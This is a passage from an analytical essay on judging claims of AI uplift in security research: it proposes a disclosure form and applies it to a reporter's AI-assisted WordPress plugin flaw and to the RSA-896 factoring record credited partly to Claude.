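| GCVE | No | Only for the record's content | Recommended if known | No | No |
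| CVE pilot | Reproducible evidence and human validation | No | No | No | No |
| Eclipse list | Whether anyone verified it independently | The prompt, but not people's work at each stage | Yes | Runs and retries, but no cost or human hours | No |

The last column is empty in every row. That is reasonable, because these rules are meant to help people catalogue and fix flaws, and a maintainer can fix a flaw without knowing whether somebody would have found it without AI. But a company can comply with every rule and still have no evidence of uplift. Reports under STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological tests, should include the number of runs and a human baseline, but STREAM doesn't yet cover security.

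Bug-bounty platforms have also focused on whether reports are sound. HackerOne's policy led XBOW's staff to review its findings, but XBOW could still announce its ranking without disclosing how many findings the staff had held back.

Academic conferences have artifact review, in which reviewers try out the code and data behind a paper. The field needs this check because so few studies supply materials that work. But reviewers can run a package successfully without learning that its authors left out 900 failed runs, and if nobody made a baseline comparison, they have none to run. To catch these omissions, conferences would have to ask explicitly for the list of runs and the baseline.

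### Who could refuse a claim

Medical editors could enforce trial registration because researchers needed to publish in their journals. A company can announce a discovery on its own website, but it usually still wants something from others, such as an identifier, a place in a ranking, a conference talk or a contract. Whoever provides it can ask for evidence.

The authorities that issue CVE identifiers would be the wrong gatekeepers for most claims that AI helped. Under their rules, they should assign an identifier when they have reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, and lean towards assigning one when they can't decide. This is sensible because users need to know about a dangerous flaw whether or not its finder kept good notes, and withholding the identifier to punish the finder would mostly harm users.

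The pilot is the exception because becoming a numbering authority is a privilege, and the companies involved are rich and make the largest claims. The CVE Program could require each participant to state the model, the number of runs and the human work behind its findings, once per campaign if that is easier. The formal review at the end of the six months would be a good time to add this requirement. The programme's board can already revoke the status of an authority that seriously or repeatedly breaks the rules, so it would have some means of enforcing the requirement.

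A bounty platform could use the same approach. It should accept a valid report from anyone, since refusing one leaves the flaw unfixed, but it doesn't have to rank an "autonomous" system on a public leaderboard. It could require a contribution statement before ranking one, and publish the number of duplicate and rejected reports, which it already has, beside the ranking.

Conferences are the closest equivalent to medical journals because they can refuse a paper. But as *The BMJ* found, authors can publish elsewhere, and in this field companies can use their own blogs. A strict conference would still be useful, because readers could ask why a company had not submitted its most impressive result there.

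Customers may be in the best position to check these claims. A large buyer can ask for the full run log under a confidentiality agreement, or run the product on its own code alongside a fuzzer and a cheaper model, each with the same budget. The comparison would give it a baseline for the code it cares about. But the buyer has little reason to publish the result, so the next customer has to start again.

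Only governments can compel disclosure from a company that wants nothing from any of these people, and some in the industry would like governments to do so. In June 2026 the security company Rapid7 presented a policy paper at a White House consultation. Rapid7's summary of the paper, *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026), calls for "rigorous data standards for published capability claims", independent verification before AI companies expand access to their models, and broad access through transparent procedures.

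Rapid7 sells products that help customers decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, so it would probably benefit from some of its own proposals, such as requiring each AI-discovered flaw to come with guidance on whether an attacker can reach it. That is a reason to read the details closely, but the summary doesn't specify what data a claim should include, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that refused.

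The proposal to verify claims before expanding access is still the most promising part, because at that point the company wants to release something and a reviewer can say no. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests models of this kind, so the proposal wouldn't require a new kind of body. But such an institute would have to check the comparison behind any claim of uplift, as well as what the model can do.

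### The burden on volunteers and small teams

Extra requirements take time, and the people who receive bug reports have little to spare. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on AI-enabled discovery, for which more than 700 people registered. Participants described tenfold increases in reports, along with backlogs and burnout. Open-source maintainers in particular tended to say that automation had barely reduced their manual work. Participants reached no clear consensus on wider changes to the programme.

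One panellist, Stig Palmquist, complained that the length of AI-generated reports makes genuine findings harder to assess. He wanted reports to give only the detail needed to understand and reproduce a problem, with a proof of concept, tests and a proposed patch where possible. Requiring every report to include a full account of prompts, costs and human hours would make findings even harder to assess.

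Longer disclosure forms wouldn't necessarily keep bad reports out, because a model that can invent a convincing vulnerability can also fill in a form convincingly. Several participants said that obvious rubbish is disappearing and that wrong reports now often look professional. Automated checks are more useful at this stage. MINT, a triage system that Jessy Ayala and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, are developing, checks, among other things, whether the files and functions named in a report exist before a maintainer reads it.

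Participants reported growing distrust of AI-generated reports, so an independent researcher who admits to using Claude risks a slower or more hostile reading. An AI company gains publicity from the same admission. If disclosure stays voluntary, public records will tend to over-represent companies that sell AI and under-represent individuals who use it without saying so. Asking every reporter the same short question, with "no AI used" as a possible answer, would reduce this bias without adding much work, though it wouldn't remove it, because people can lie.

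Small teams have a stronger objection to baselines than to the short question. Ken Williams of Broadcom told the forum that frontier security models require money and infrastructure that many organisations and researchers lack. A two-person team that can barely afford one search can't be expected to pay for a second with a fuzzer, let alone recruit 200 developers for a trial. If only large companies could meet the standard, some of the people with the most informative experience of uplift would be unable to report it.

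It is fairest to require more disclosure for larger claims. Somebody who reports one flaw without making claims about AI's abilities should give the maintainer a good report and a line naming the model. Somebody who adds that AI did most of the work should also publish a contribution statement. A company that credits its own product with thousands of discoveries or a tenfold speed-up should also publish the counts, the effort involved and the comparison it used. It can put all of this on its own website so that the volunteers who fix the flaws don't have to read it.

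## A reporting form, filled in for two published claims

The form below combines the disclosures described so far into ten items that can fit on one page. It has a short version for a person who reports a single flaw and a full version for an organisation that makes a headline claim. No standards body has approved the form, and nobody has tested whether it improves reporting.

### The form

| Item | Short version | Full version |
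|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact claim | One sentence naming the flaw and the software | The headline, then the same claim with its unit, dates and test conditions |
| 2. Counts by stage | Flaws reported, and false leads along the way | Findings at every stage from candidate to fix, without duplicates or known flaws |
| 3. System | Model and version, and the version of the software searched | Also the scaffold, prompts, hints, safeguards, web access and training cutoff |
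| 4. Effort | Rough hours and money, including dead ends | Every run, the total cost, and human hours spent preparing, steering and checking |
| 5. Contribution statement | One sentence on what you did and one on what the AI did | The eight-stage table, with the number of times people stopped or corrected the model |
| 6. Baseline | "None" will usually do | The comparison, its result and its uncertainty |
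| 7. Records kept | Whether you saved the chats | The list of runs, the transcripts, how long you will keep them and who may see them |
| 8. What you are withholding | Details you will hold back until the fix is out | Each thing you are holding back, the reason, and the date or event that ends the secrecy |
| 9. Who confirmed it | The maintainer, a bounty programme, or nobody yet | Each reviewer, what they tested, who chose them and who paid them |
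| 10. Financial interests | Any bounty, and your employer if it sells the AI | Products, investments, free credits and early access, for the team and its reviewers |

"None" and "unknown" are complete answers if they are true. A company can write "none" under baseline, but it then has to drop "ten times faster" from its headline because it has no baseline to support the comparison.

The full version requires far more work because buyers and regulators who act on a headline claim usually can't check it, whereas maintainers can test a report of one flaw. An organisation that has run a model thousands of times also has logs, invoices and staff to compile them, while one person with a chatbot has little more than a chat history.

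The size of the claim decides which version of the form applies. A lone researcher who says that AI lets anyone find flaws is making a claim about everyone, and needs to either complete the full version or narrow the claim. A company that reports one flaw can use the short version. If it reports 500 flaws one at a time and then announces the total, the announcement needs the full version. Otherwise, companies could avoid the harder questions by splitting up their claims.

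In the two cases below, an item is "disclosed" if a reader could use the answer without asking anything further, "partly disclosed" if something important is missing, and "absent" if there is no answer. Adding the marks up into a score would be a mistake, because an announcement can fully disclose nine of the ten items and still contain no evidence of uplift if the baseline is absent.

### The reporter and the WordPress plugin

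In November 2026, Otto, the CyberScoop reporter who cannot code, claimed that AI helped him find a flaw in six hours. He also made a much broader claim, that for many classes of bugs, "the barrier for discovery has disappeared".

Gemini Flash 3.8, one of Otto's two free models, helped him look for software that was popular enough to matter but less closely studied than Linux. The search led to WordPress plugins that handle files. Otto, who writes about cybersecurity for a living, agreed partly because he remembered attackers exploiting similar software on a much larger scale. A beginner without that background would have had less to go on. He chose WPIDE, which more than 40,000 sites use and which lets a site's administrators edit files and run code from their dashboard. The AI then told him what to install and explained an unfamiliar security term.

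WPIDE was a promising place to look for flaws. The security company Wordfence lists four earlier ones in the plugin and one in a component it uses, all published between 2022 and 2024. More importantly, the technical report, *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4* (Otto, 2026), describes the new flaw as an incomplete fix for one that became public on 2 July. A recent fix is a natural place to look for another flaw. The report doesn't say whether Otto or his chatbots had information about the July flaw when they began. If they had, whoever found it deserves part of the credit.

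| Item | Mark | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Disclosed | One flaw, CVE-2026-124251, in a named plugin |
| Counts by stage | Partly disclosed | One flaw reported, confirmed and fixed, but no clear count of false leads |
| System | Partly disclosed | Gemini Flash 3.8 and GLM-5.3-Flash, but not what they could look up online |
| Effort | Disclosed | Six hours, with free models |
| Contribution statement | Partly disclosed | A diary of the search, but some steps have no named author |
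| Baseline | Absent | No comparison with a search without AI |
| Records kept | Partly disclosed | The diary, with an illustration that its caption calls "a representation" of Gemini's advice |
| What he withheld | Disclosed | Nothing significant by the time he published |
| Who confirmed it | Disclosed | Patchstack, the security company that received the report, and the plugin's developer, who credited Otto |
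| Financial interests | Partly disclosed | His employer published the story, but it is unclear whether he received a bounty |

This is a very good report of a single flaw, better than many companies manage. The evidence that the flaw is real is especially strong because Otto's tests included a negative control, the harmless comparison that Syed and Khan recommend, and the developer released a fix nine days after the report. Otto published the technical details 15 days after the fix, half the wait that Trail of Bits describes as best practice.

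The contribution statement needs more work. The technical report says "source review confirms" the flaw in version 3.6.2 of the plugin, but doesn't say who reviewed it. Otto describes himself as better with words than code, so a model presumably did most of the review. The report's header says the flaw was "verified against 3.6.0–3.6.2", but the details mention live tests only on 3.6.0. The official record lists every version up to 3.6.4 as affected, so the header was probably right. But a reader who saw only the header would think somebody had tested both versions, when the evidence for 3.6.2 came only from reading its code.

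The severity is also slightly overstated. CyberScoop's summary of the article calls the flaw critical, but its score is 8.8 out of 10, and "critical" starts at 9.0. The July flaw had the same score, which OffSeq's *CVE-2026-57766* (2026) labels "High". The attack also works only if somebody tricks a logged-in administrator, a condition that is easy to miss in the technical report's title, which calls the attack "unauthenticated". (In security, this means that the attacker needs no account.)

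Otto's larger claim is about novices in general, and one success says little about them. Suppose that only 2% of beginners would find a publishable flaw in six hours. If 100 of them tried, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$1-(1-0.02)^{100} = 87\%$$

and that person could write much the same article. Nothing suggests that Otto was one of a hundred. If he was the only one who tried, and would have published a failure just as readily, his success is some evidence that the rate isn't tiny, since at a rate of 2% he would have been very lucky. But a reporter who spends six hours finding nothing has a much weaker story, so readers are less likely to hear about failures.

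A claim about novices would need a randomised trial of the kind described earlier, with several targets. The trial should also count the false reports that participants wanted to send, because a beginner who can't judge a model's output may waste so much of a maintainer's time that it outweighs the value of finding a real flaw.

The strongest sentence the evidence supports is "A cybersecurity reporter who cannot code found a high-severity flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours with help from free AI models, after an earlier fix had left the plugin exposed."

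Otto's headline, "AI helped me find one in six hours", stays within that, because the diary describes a contribution by AI. The evidence doesn't support the statement that the barrier has disappeared, or his inference that thousands of other people are discovering they can do the same. Both may be true, but Otto would need to fill in the full form to make those claims.

### Factoring RSA-896

The second claim is about mathematics and computing power. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of factoring, which here means recovering two large prime numbers from their product. In 1991 the company RSA Security began publishing such products as a challenge. Some are named for their length in decimal digits, such as RSA-260, and others for their length in bits, such as RSA-896, which has 270 digits.

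| Number | Bits | Date factored | Credited to | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | 28 February 2020 | Six researchers | Tens of thousands of computers over several months |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | Eric Lu of Cognition, with the company's AI agent Devin | About 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 | Stephen Weis of Anthropic, with Claude | About 30 GPU-years over ten days |

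(A GPU-year is one graphics processor, the kind of chip that also runs AI models, working for a year.)

In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) announced the third record in one sentence, followed by the number and its two factors. The factors are almost perfect evidence that the result is real. They end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so their product ends in 391, as RSA-896 does. A computer can check the remaining digits in an instant. The result is also new as far as anyone knows, and Claude can't have remembered factors that nobody had published.

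Weis had asked for this kind of proof before, when the mathematician Claus Schnorr announced in 2021 that he had a method that "destroyed" RSA. Weis suggested that Schnorr post the factors of RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number that remained unfactored for another five years.

### What the factors leave open

Lu's announcement shows that a correct factor is little evidence of how it was found. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that on 3 September he posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". Lu joked that he had used "good old paper and pencil". Another Cognition engineer said the work might have taken at least seven months "by hand", meaning with computers but without AI. The magazine concluded that Lu had seemingly used no AI, though it mentioned conflicting reports from Devin itself.

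It also guessed that he had tested random primes until one worked, which is impossible because there are about $3\times10^{127}$ primes with 130 digits. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a news item by kjfriedo, instead credits GPUs and AI agents with helping. Everyone could agree on the factor and still give opposite accounts of what the AI had done.

The form for RSA-896 has similar gaps. These marks cover Weis's page and a summary of the work by Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

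| Item | Mark | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Disclosed | The number, both factors, the date and "with Claude" |
| Counts by stage | Partly disclosed | One number factored, but nothing about failed or abandoned attempts |
| System | Partly disclosed | Claude, GPUs and existing factoring software, but no model version |
| Effort | Partly disclosed | Ten days and about 30 GPU-years, but no tokens or human hours |
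| Contribution statement | Partly disclosed | Weis used Claude to adapt the software, but it is unclear who chose the method and ran the computation |
| Baseline | Absent | No estimate of how long the work would have taken without Claude |
| Records kept | Absent | No mention of code, logs or transcripts |
| What he is withholding | Absent | No statement about whether he is holding anything back |
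| Who confirmed it | Disclosed | Anyone can multiply the factors |
| Financial interests | Partly disclosed | Weis's page doesn't mention that he works for the company that sells Claude |

Weis's page is a short personal note, so it's unfair to fault him for not writing a technical report. But people have used his result as evidence of what AI can do, and the factors alone aren't enough to support that claim. He might have withheld the adapted software because some old systems still use 1024-bit keys, which would be a good reason. If so, he could say that in one line under item 8.

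Claude, existing software, GPUs and Weis's direction all contributed to the record. It is more useful to ask what would have happened without each of them than to ask for Claude's percentage of the credit. A percentage would not help because, if all four were needed to break the record that month, each could be given nearly all the credit.

The published figures already provide some evidence on the GPUs. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such records, both September records used a GPU version of the number field sieve, the standard method for factoring numbers of this size. The site calls the advance "faster engineering, not a math break". The difficulty of factoring a number $N$ with this method grows roughly as

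$$L(N)=\exp\left(\left(\tfrac{64}{9}\right)^{1/3}(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

By this formula, RSA-260 is about 2.6 times as hard to factor as RSA-250, and RSA-896 is about 2.6 times as hard as RSA-260. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, told Scientific American that he expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much effort as RSA-250. Weis used about 2.2 times as much GPU time as Lu had estimated for his own record.

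So the two projects were about equally efficient, although they used AI agents from different companies. Their GPUs may have differed and the formula is approximate, but Weis's larger number seems to come mostly from using more computing. The comparison is therefore not evidence that Claude did the job better than Devin.

Access to hardware mattered too, and somebody with Claude but no access to a data centre could not have set this record. Using thirty GPU-years of computing in ten days requires about 1,100 GPUs running constantly. Lu put the market price of his computing at about $400,000, which implies roughly $900,000 for Weis's. Both used spare capacity, so the extra cost to their employers was much lower, though busy chips use more electricity than idle ones.

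The existing software took a great deal of human work. According to SciTechDaily, the 2020 team used CADO-NFS, a free program from a French research group. Eisele doesn't name the program that Claude adapted, but naming it would properly credit the people who wrote it. LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records*, a list kept by a French computing lab, names all six people behind RSA-250 and all thirteen behind the 2009 record. It would be odd if the move to AI agents made human contributions harder to trace.

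An inexpensive test could measure how much the adaptation and the GPUs contributed together. The sieve spends most of its time collecting small results called relations, so the test wouldn't require factoring the whole number again. Weis could run the original program on ordinary processors and the adapted one on GPUs for an hour each, then compare how many relations each collected per dollar.

Claude's own contribution is harder to measure because there is no baseline for a skilled programmer adapting the same software without AI. If the ten days were all computing time, the adapted program was ready by 9 September, six days after Lu's announcement. That would be very quick for one person working by hand, so a large time saving is plausible. But Weis may have started before the announcement, so readers need to know when he began and how many hours he spent.

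The long gap before September is weaker evidence than it seems. The 2020 record stood for six and a half years, and then two records fell in 16 days. But Thomé described factoring RSA-260 as "certainly feasible", though "not exactly low-hanging fruit", so the record may have lasted partly because few people wanted to use that much computing to break it.

The strongest claim the evidence supports is: "Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 in ten days, with about 30 GPU-years of computing and existing software that he had used Claude to adapt for GPUs." Unless Weis has an estimate of how long this would have taken without Claude, he should add that he doesn't know.

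The headline of Ivezic (2026), *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, is accurate, and the article's summary mentions the idle GPUs but not the existing software. The phrase "with Claude" allows for other contributions. Eisele's subtitle refers to "Claude's Result", which doesn't, and a reader could easily take it to mean that Claude had found a new way to break RSA. Neither should worry anyone who uses the current standard, RSA-2048, which *Is RSA broken?* estimates to be about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896.

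### Warning signs to look for in five minutes

Most readers won't fill in a form for every announcement. Each of the following signs points to something the reader should look for before repeating a claim, though none of them shows that the claim is false.

- **The number has no stage.** Search the announcement for "confirmed" and "fixed", and see whether different numbers appear beside them.
- **The price or time may cover only the successful run.** In Kues (2026), *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE*, the headline goes on to say that the author found one with an OpenAI model and $25. A reader should check whether a figure like that covers the whole search. The $500,000 isn't a baseline either, because it is what a secret attack is worth to a buyer, not what it costs to find one.
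- **The headline and the text credit different people.** The headline of Kovacs (2026), *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, mentions only the agents, but the article's summary says that they were "working with cryptographers".
- **Nobody is named as doing a step.** Phrases such as "source review confirmed" or "the finding was validated" may refer to an expert, an employee or the model itself.
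- **A speed-up has no starting point.** Look for the earlier rate, and for whether the team was already using AI.
- **The severity rating comes from the finder or the model.** Look up the CVE record, which takes a minute, and compare the words as well as the score.
- **Nothing failed.** Real searches produce dead ends and false alarms. If an announcement mentions none, somebody has probably left them out.
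- **Important conditions appear only in a footnote.** Look for disabled safeguards, missing defences, or code that somebody had already selected for the model.
- **The proof is for a different claim.** Check whether the announcement uses a working exploit or a correct factor as proof that the AI worked alone.
- **The evidence is secret with no end date.** A reader can't tell a temporary embargo from a permanent one unless the team says when it will end.
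- **One person's success becomes a claim about everyone.** Look for the sentence where "I" turns into "anyone", and see what evidence comes between them.
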